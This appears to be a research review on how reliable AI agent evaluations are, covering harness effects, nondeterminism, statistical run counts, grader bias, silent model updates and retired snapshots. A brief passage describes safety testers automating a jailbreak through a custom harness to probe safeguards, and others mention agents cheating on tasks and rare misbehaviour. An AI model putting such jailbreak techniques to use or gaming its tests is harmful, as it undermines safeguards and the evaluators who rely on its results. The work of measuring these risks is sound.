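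All this evidence comes from question-answering tests, and agents that can act may respond differently to a change of harness. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that putting a model inside a scientific agent could change how often it complied with harmful requests, though some harnesses left compliance unchanged or reduced it. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of harness affected the safety of coding agents more for stronger models than for weaker ones, which often caused harm whatever the harness.

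### Why more tasks may not settle a ranking

Agent leaderboards often rank models, although each score comes from a model in a particular harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, examined how much such rankings would change with other tasks and harnesses. Its main data came from nearly 30,000 runs covering 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks.

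The team calculated a reliability figure for each benchmark, which is the share of the relevant variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the competitors. A figure of 1 would mean a perfectly stable ranking. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for model-harness pairs and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models.

Both sets of figures come from the same runs. If a model does unusually well in one harness, a customer who will use that model with that harness can count the advantage as real. But someone who wants to know which model is better in general has to treat it as noise, because it may vanish in another harness.

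Adding tasks reduces the luck involved in choosing them, but it cannot remove this second kind of noise. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches a ceiling:

V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / n_harness)

V_model is the variance between models once their results are averaged over harnesses. V_interaction is the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better than others, and n_harness is the number of harnesses in the test. If V_model is 1, V_interaction is 0.5 and there are two harnesses, the ceiling is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Adding tasks would not raise it, but adding two more harnesses would raise it to about 0.89. With only one harness, the ceiling would be about 0.67. The formula leaves out any effect that a harness has equally on all models, because it does not change their order.

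Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of model rankings on each of the nine benchmarks would rise by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. For a claim about general ability, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help much more, raising projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, but this would not help an evaluator who wants to know about one dangerous skill.

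These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how consistent the order of the models is across harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151, with a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The data are therefore better evidence that this leaderboard cannot support a firm ranking of models than that the order really changes so much between harnesses.

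In other tests, the order of the models has been stable. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long AI research tasks under three harness settings. The models kept the same order in all three, and the harness mainly affected how much results varied between identical runs. But with only three models, there were few pairs with scores close enough for a change of harness to reverse their order.

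### How a harness can matter little on average and still change the winner

Gringras found that the type of harness explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in results, compared with 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. This doesn't contradict Hardy and colleagues' finding that harnesses can change a ranking, because the two results concern different quantities.

Suppose model A scores 70 percent in one harness and 50 percent in another, while model B scores 50 percent in the first and 70 percent in the second. Both harnesses average 60 percent, so the choice of harness has no average effect, but it determines which model scores higher. Gringras's 0.5 percent figure measures the average effect, and V_interaction measures the reversal. Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 came close to this pattern in Gringras's sycophancy results, where their scores changed by similar amounts in opposite directions.

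The average therefore helps show whether harnesses generally make models less safe, but a company that plans to run Opus 4.6 in a map-reduce product needs the result for that combination.

### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI's playbook proposes that evaluators choose the harness according to the claim they want to support. For a capability claim, they should use the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably have. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, they should report the score as a lower bound. For a comparison, they should use one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance.

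To support a claim about safeguards, a test should use a harness that a serious attacker might build. AISI's experts did this when they tested GPT-5.5, using Codex to create a harness that applied their jailbreak automatically and kept it in place over a long conversation. A test with single prompts might not have shown how much the jailbreak helped an attacker. OpenAI also warns of the opposite mistake of giving testers so many resources that their results exaggerate the danger from the attackers in question.

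The strongest possible elicitation is most justified when it would be dangerous to conclude wrongly that a model lacks a capability. A government that wants to know whether a model can break into company networks gains little from learning that it fails in a basic harness, because an attacker can build a better one. But evaluators never know that they have found the best setup, and they seldom put the same effort into every model. Starace notes that in its original study of time horizons, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on harnesses for two of the models and less on the others. After such uneven work, differences between models' scores partly reflect differences in the evaluators' effort.

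A common harness avoids that problem, but it can suit one model and hinder another because developers may train a model to use tools in a particular way, as *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. Using several harnesses reduces this effect, as the ceiling formula implies, but multiplies the number of runs.

For most safety decisions, evaluators should therefore prioritise eliciting the best performance they can from each model, and use a common set of harnesses to track progress. They can also publish the curve of scores across several computing budgets, as AISI recommends, so that readers can see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a short run.

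### Who should supply the harness?

OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, and advises them on how to get the best performance. The company reasons that many users will reach the models through Codex, so a test in a stripped-down harness could miss what those users can do. The developer also knows things about its model's training that outsiders can only guess.

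The objection is that the company being evaluated would then supply part of the test setup. If its advice left out a useful technique, the evaluators might underestimate the model without realising it. An update to the harness could also change scores between two tests. The risk of bias is greater when evaluators compare companies. OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents. Its code is public, but inspecting it cannot show how far OpenAI trained its own models to work with Codex.

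There is some evidence that outsiders can do without the developers' harnesses. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses and found that neither product did better, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This fits Buchanan and colleagues' finding that much of Codex's advantage over Terminus-2 came from speed. But METR tested only two models, both now old, and OpenAI's results with GPT-5.5 show that a missing feature such as compaction can matter.

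Dependence on the harness is much less worrying if evaluators treat the developer's harness as a minimum, which is how OpenAI describes it, and also test the model in one they control. For a capability claim, they can report the higher of the two scores after checking that the agent did not cheat. If the model scores clearly higher in their own harness, the developer's recommended setup understated its capability. If it scores higher in the developer's, they can look for the feature responsible and add it to their own.

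## How much would the result change if the same test were run again?

An evaluator who fixes the model, the harness, the token budget and the tasks will still get a somewhat different result each time. For example, *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times on the same 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so an average can be stable even when results on many individual tasks are not.

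### Why identical runs differ

A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the same input should produce the same output.

A model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0, where it is set to always pick the most likely next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers sent an open-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

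The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. An evaluator's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is, because a small rounding difference can change which token the model chooses when two are nearly tied.

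When the lab made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. LMSYS applied the method to other open software for running models and reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Evaluators can accept the slowdown when they run an open-weight model on their own machines, but with a closed model they depend on the provider to apply the method. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) configured five hosted models to be deterministic and ran eight tasks ten times. Accuracy still varied by up to 15 percent between runs.

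Agents' results also vary because their tools and sandboxes don't behave identically every time. A website may respond slowly, or a program may briefly need more memory than the sandbox allows. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an infrastructure error rate of 5.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when its engineers strictly enforced the benchmark's memory and processor limits. Tripling the limits cut the rate to 2.1 percent without clearly changing the scores, since most of the affected runs were failing anyway. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 points over strict enforcement, largely because agents could then use memory-intensive approaches. The engineers also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's responses, though they did not measure this. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since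 used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much all this matters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent solves a problem if its code changes pass the project's automated tests. The study tested all 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran the whole benchmark ten times for each, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

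The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, where Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8 and 25.2 percent in one harness. Temperature 0 also lowered another model's average from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, so an evaluator who chooses it for repeatability may underestimate the model.

Those gaps are between the highest and lowest scores in ten runs, so they are larger than the usual difference between two runs. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, two runs would differ by about 1.7 points on average, and the highest and lowest of ten runs would differ by about 4.6.

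A tiny difference between two runs can grow. Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the web framework Django, and wrote the same first 93 tokens both times. In one run it then wrote "Let me search", searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. In the other it wrote "Let me check", searched a whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences, but they did not test this.

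All three models are open-weight and well below the frontier, and neither harness used compaction, so the figures may not apply to the strongest agents. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on 32 web applications, provides some evidence about newer models. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those last two models' grades differed by only 0.001, far too little to rank them. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but it seems a strong model can be either very steady or about as variable as a weaker one.

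### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators who repeat each task can report more than the average success rate, known as pass@1. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs on a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

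C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain no success. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The estimate of pass^5 is 0, because no choice of five runs can contain only successes when there are just three. An agent with a true success rate of 30 percent would still succeed in all five runs about once in 400 sets of five runs, so the estimate of 0 does not prove that the agent could never do it.

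Pass@k is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked, while pass^k is relevant to a company that lets an agent handle refunds without supervision. If the cases are independent, an agent that gets 90 percent of refunds right has only a 59 percent chance of getting five in a row right. Neither measure includes the damage from failed attempts, which may alert a defender or charge a customer the wrong amount.

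In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one agent solved an average of 34.4 percent of tasks in a single run (pass@1), 52.9 percent at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5 percent in all five (pass^5). With the same 34.4 percent chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would have been about 88 percent and its pass^5 about 0.5 percent. The two figures were much closer together because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. Evaluators therefore cannot work out either measure from the average success rate alone.

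### Reliability as something separate from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure reliability more broadly. They divided it into consistency across identical runs, robustness to changes in wording or tools, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how often and how badly it breaks rules). They defined 12 measures of these four properties and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench in five identical runs.

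Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, much less than accuracy. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. They tended to take similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Most coped well when tools returned errors, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their confidence was more realistic on average, but on GAIA it was no better a guide to which answers were wrong.

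The gap between accuracy and reliability may partly reflect how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more useful, but its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0. With only five runs, the score is also too high on average (0.2 instead of 0 for an agent with a true success rate of one half), so the low consistency in the results is probably real. The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and another harness might change the pattern.

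### How many runs a comparison needs

Evaluators often want to know whether one agent is really better than another. The number of runs they need of each is roughly:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (80 percent power). With s = 1.5 points and d = 2 points, the formula gives 8.8, so each agent needs about nine full runs of the benchmark. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36 runs per agent. With a single run of each agent, the smallest difference detectable with the same power is about 6 points.

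On a single task, evaluators may need far more runs, because there are no other tasks to average out chance variation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored the result on flights the agents had never seen. They ran six pairings of an agent product and an open-weight model 52 times each. Scores from identical runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time, and separating the pairings reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

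Three attempts were still useful to someone who only wanted a good program. Choosing the best of three attempts that followed the data rules raised the median score by 0.0081, about three quarters of that standard deviation. A company can therefore benefit from a few attempts with one agent long before it has enough data to tell which agent is best.

The benefit of each additional run falls quickly. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents trade in a simulated marketplace, about 35 percent of the variation in final wealth came from differences between runs of the same model. Averaging five runs gave a reliability of 0.893, where 1 would mean no noise from repeated runs, and averaging ten raised it only to 0.944. But every run used the same simulated market, so more runs could not show whether the models would rank in the same order in a different one.

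### The same test with different tasks

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its designers could have chosen, and another equally good selection would give a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from run-to-run variation:

total variance = variance between tasks + average variance between runs on the same task

Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from variation in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Running them again would change nothing, but the second model might easily score lower than the first on another 100 questions.

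The uncertainty that matters depends on whether a claim is about the exact questions in the test or the wider set of similar questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the exact questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set "generalized accuracy". According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The calculation that nine runs are needed treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it applies to benchmark accuracy.

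Suppose one agent's advantage over another varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 500 tasks, the average advantage would have a standard error of 0.9 points even if each task were run an unlimited number of times, so a 2-point lead would be reasonably convincing. With only 32 tasks, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and a 2-point lead could easily come from the choice of tasks.

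Evaluators can detect smaller differences between two models by giving both the same tasks, because models often fail on the same ones. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models would need to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if evaluators ignored this overlap. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs are therefore often worthwhile, although they cannot make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

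### When a behaviour never appears

The 3/n bound for failed attacks also applies when an agent never misbehaves during testing. If the agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misconduct in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a p of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A clean result in 300 runs therefore gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent. The approximation is poor for very small samples. After five clean runs, it gives 60 percent, while the exact bound is 45 percent.

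Showing that an agent misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs with no misbehavior. Even at that low rate, a widely used agent that performs a million tasks could misbehave about 100 times.

Repeating the same few scenarios is also a poor substitute for writing new ones. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 20 scenarios 50 times and sees no misconduct. If all 1,000 runs were independent, the upper bound on the misconduct rate would be 0.3 percent. But if some situations trigger the behaviour nearly every time and others never do, the evaluator has effectively tested only 20 situations, and up to about 14 percent of similar situations could trigger it.

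*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 answers to each prompt, and suggested that evaluators can stop once this happens. Stopping then is sensible for common failures but risky for rare ones. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, 50 answers will contain no failure about 60 percent of the time, and the estimate will have settled at zero.

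### Deciding when to stop

AISI has built a tool, optstop, designed to save runs while avoiding this problem. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how the tool keeps updating a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops when that range is narrow enough or when more data barely narrows it. It can stop repeating one question while continuing with others whose results are less certain.

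In tests with 200 questions and ten repetitions of each, optstop would have cut the number of trials by 57 to 97 percent. The scores would have differed from those of the full tests by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that the savings would be smaller if fewer trials were planned. The tests used mathematics, science and writing benchmarks, so they do not show how well the method works for long agent runs, where the savings would be most valuable.

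When the estimated success rate falls below 1 percent, optstop treats its range as five times wider than it is, to avoid missing rare successes. In a simple model with no successes, a 97 percent range becomes narrower than 5 percentage points after about 70 trials. The safeguard would raise that to about 350. But even after 350 failures, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent, which would be too high to ignore if one success could do serious harm. For such a test, evaluators should choose the number of runs based on the success rate they need to rule out.

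### When the grader makes mistakes

Grader errors also matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of 10,000 runs, and a model grader catches 95 percent of the violations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98 percent of the clean runs (its specificity). The grader flags 95 of the 100 violations and 198 of the 9,900 clean runs. About two thirds of the 293 flagged runs are therefore false alarms, and an evaluator who counted flags would report a violation rate of 2.9 percent, nearly three times the true rate. If half the runs contained violations, about 98 percent of the same grader's flags would be correct.

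In principle, evaluators can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate)/(sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (0.0293 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02), or 1 percent. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the evaluator assumed 2.5 percent instead of 2, the estimate would fall to less than half a percent. Measuring a 2 percent false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 runs that people had already checked and found clean.

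It is usually easier for people to read every flagged run, as AISI's reviewers did in the sabotage study. That removes the false alarms but doesn't find the five violations the grader missed. Those five are among more than 9,700 unflagged runs, and a random check of 300 would probably find none. Evaluators can learn more about what a grader misses by giving it transcripts with known violations, though planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

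More runs cannot fix a grader that errs consistently in one direction. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* points out that model graders tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model family. If a grader favours its own family, repeated runs can make a comparison very precise and still put the wrong model first. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a statistical model that estimates the grader's effect on the score along with the effect the evaluator wants to study. For example, it could include one term for the model being tested and another for whether a person or a language model did the grading. Evaluators still need human grades for some of the answers, because without them they could not tell whether a family's higher scores reflect better work or a biased grader.

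## Can a result be reproduced after the model has changed?

More runs and better graders make a result more reliable for the model version tested, but developers soon replace that version. In 2026, AISI tested two versions that were both called Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed the Cooling Tower range.

To check AISI's first result, a researcher needs the first version of the model, with the same harness, token budget and tasks. A different result would then point to chance, a mistake or some difference in the set-up. The current version is needed to test whether the conclusion still holds, but a different result may then mean only that the model has changed.

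Scores alone may not reveal such a change. The first version finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the second in 6 of 10. But if a single model succeeded 45 percent of the time, two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. AISI knew the versions were different because Anthropic had supplied both, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* explains. Ordinary customers often aren't told when a model has changed.

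### One name, several systems

A developer can replace a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or change something around them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for any change that materially affects what users see and has no public record of what changed and when. A new safety filter would count even if the weights stayed the same.

The parts of a system differ in how visible their changes are and in how much an evaluator has to test again:

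| What changes | What an outsider can notice | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new version name, or different answers under the old name | Every test that supports a current claim |
| Safeguards and routing | New refusals, or a notice that another model answered | Safeguard tests, harmless requests, and any other test that passed through the safeguards |
| Serving software and hardware | Slightly different token probabilities, seldom an announcement | A sample of tasks, then the full set if scores move |
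| Harness | A new version number, if the developer publishes one | Agent tasks, especially long ones |
| The test itself | The evaluator's own list of changes | Older models on the new version |

The model name in a customer's request may be an alias, which the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases over 19 months. All nine developers they examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Eight kept public release notes, which covered new models and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Seven of the developers also ran a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used.

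The same weights can also behave differently at different hosts, the companies that run models for customers. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. Hosts may also use quantization, which saves memory by storing the weights with fewer digits and can change a model's answers. Of seven hosts, only Together AI published the quantization setting for each model.

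### Linking a published test to the served model

To apply a safety report to a product, a reader needs to know which version the developer evaluated, which version now answers requests, and which changes would lead the developer to test again. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), looked for this information in the public documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None documented the full link, which the audit calls a "chain of custody".

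The audit also included small tests of live systems, one of which repeated the same requests over 30 days. The systems' behaviour varied with time, language and host. But without public information linking the live systems to a particular evaluated version, outsiders could not tell what caused the variation or whether the published evaluation still applied.

Abraham and Bucknall's separate survey suggests that verification is a bigger problem than a lack of testing. Seven of the nine developers surveyed published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one evaluated. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers could request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report does not specify which snapshot produced its figures. One person scored the survey and a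 co-author checked the evidence, both using public information. Developers may keep better records internally or share them with evaluators under private agreements.

Anthropic came closest to evaluating the same model it released. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible precaution against underestimating danger, but it means that a lower score from the released model does not refute Anthropic's figure.

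Outside evaluators face a similar problem because they often receive a model while its developer is still changing it. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview applies to an early version, and AISI was unable to check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Such tests can still inform a release decision, but the evaluator would have to repeat at least some of the tasks on the released version to show that the results also apply to it.

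### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can sometimes detect an unannounced change to a model. Some providers return the logarithms of the model's token probabilities along with its answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly sends a very short prompt, asks for one token and records these numbers. Rounding makes them vary slightly even when the model has not changed, so the method compares averages.

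This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one small adjustment to the weights during further training. It is also about 1,000 times cheaper than earlier methods. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin puts the cost of checking GPT-4.1 every hour at $0.14 a year.

Many providers don't return probabilities. For those, Chauvin and others developed a second method, B3IT, which searches thousands of short prompts for ones where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. Even a slight change to the model is likely to shift the balance between them. The method depends on a low temperature. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers can no longer change this setting on the company's recent models, so B3IT would not work on them in its published form.

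Both methods revealed changes that providers had not disclosed. Together AI announced another change, but customers could easily have missed it. In January, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Anyone who later reran a test under the old name would have received results for the new model, with no error message.

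The Stability Monitor of Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, looks at the text of the answers instead. It sends a fixed set of prompts, each many times, for a total of 800 requests with answers of a few tokens each. It turns every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the whole collection forms a "fingerprint". For each prompt, it then compares the old and new answers:

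energy distance = 2 × A(old, new) − A(old, old) − A(new, new)

A is the average distance between two answers, one from each of the sets in brackets. If nothing has changed, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If old and new answers are 1.0 apart on average, and answers within each set are 0.8 apart, the result is 2 × 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4. The monitor adds up the results for all prompts. To judge whether the total could be due to chance, it shuffles the old and new answers together, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a total at least as large.

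An ordinary test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. The Stability Monitor therefore adds up evidence over successive fingerprints and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold.

In controlled trials with hourly fingerprints, the monitor detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and a quantized copy at the first opportunity. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. With one fingerprint every four hours, which is closer to normal use, detecting that drop would take three days at 4,800 requests a day.

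On live services, the monitor detected large differences between hosts of the same model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alert, while Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no change. In December the monitor flagged another host, Parasail, but could not identify the cause on its own. Parasail's staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

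These methods can also miss a change that matters for safety. If a developer adds a filter that blocks only requests for attack code, the answers to ordinary prompts will stay the same. Conversely, a single step of fine-tuning may set off an alarm without affecting any benchmark score. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat some of the evaluation, but it doesn't show that the old result is wrong.

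*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* is more pessimistic and concludes that software-only methods are fundamentally unreliable. Tests of the text need many requests and miss subtle substitutions, and ordinary variation in the probabilities makes methods that use them unreliable. The two teams probably disagree partly because they asked different questions. Chauvin and colleagues compare a service with its own past, which is easier than proving that a possibly deceptive provider is serving the model it advertises.

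### Retired snapshots

Even if a snapshot never changes, its provider will eventually withdraw it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on November 23, 2026 that the model would retire on January 22, 2027.

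These periods give a business time to switch models, but they are short for research. In January 2025, CAISI published its hijacking experiment on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic retired that version nine months later. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose cyber time horizon AISI had estimated, on November 30, 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot and o3 on December 11.

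Once a model is retired, outsiders can no longer find out whether a low score came from a poor harness or a small token budget. They also cannot run new tests on the old model to see how far its successors have advanced. Anthropic lists the loss of comparative studies among the downsides of retirement.

A model's retirement date can differ between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it from its own service. An evaluator might use such a gap to finish a study, but would first have to check that both hosts gave similar results.

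Access can also end without notice. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute that evening. It answered just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time, and the next request returned an error. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

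After its withdrawal, Fable 5 was released again with a new filter. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the filter blocked one known attack technique more than 99 percent of the time, and that the older Opus 4.8 would answer the requests the filter blocked. Safeguard results from before the withdrawal therefore no longer applied to the product. A cyber capability test run through the public service could also have mixed answers from two models, although users received a notice when Opus 4.8 answered.

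### METR changes its test

A score can change even if the model doesn't. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and revised 53. Many of the removals and revisions dealt with tasks that were confusing, scored wrongly or easy to cheat on. METR also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. The new version gave noticeably different horizons for several models:

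| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR had to re-estimate old models because comparing results across the two versions of the test would have mixed progress in AI with changes to the test. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times that of the November GPT-4 with the old version and about 59 times with the new one. Comparing GPT-5's new figure with GPT-4's old one would give a ratio of about 25, which matches neither version's result.

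The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, which would mean growth of about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the two estimates do not contradict each other. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but that figure combines old and new measurements because METR had not retested the earliest models.

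METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect to find out how much of the change came from the new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its harness and prompts suited them. On the new tasks, the three models METR ran in both systems had nearly the same horizons in each. METR concluded that most of the change came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a small share from the software.

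This check was possible only because the older models were still available. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in its original data. It left out some that developers had withdrawn, some that would have needed a substantially different harness, and some that were well behind the best models of their time. It ran the new tasks on o1-preview and one version of GPT-4, using the old software, before the developer withdrew those models.

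### Do findings carry over to the next model?

A finding that a model cannot do something may soon be out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites results on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research work. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 22 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 53 percent and GPT-6 Astra 65 percent. Someone who judged AI's usefulness in science by Opus 4.8's score would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra.

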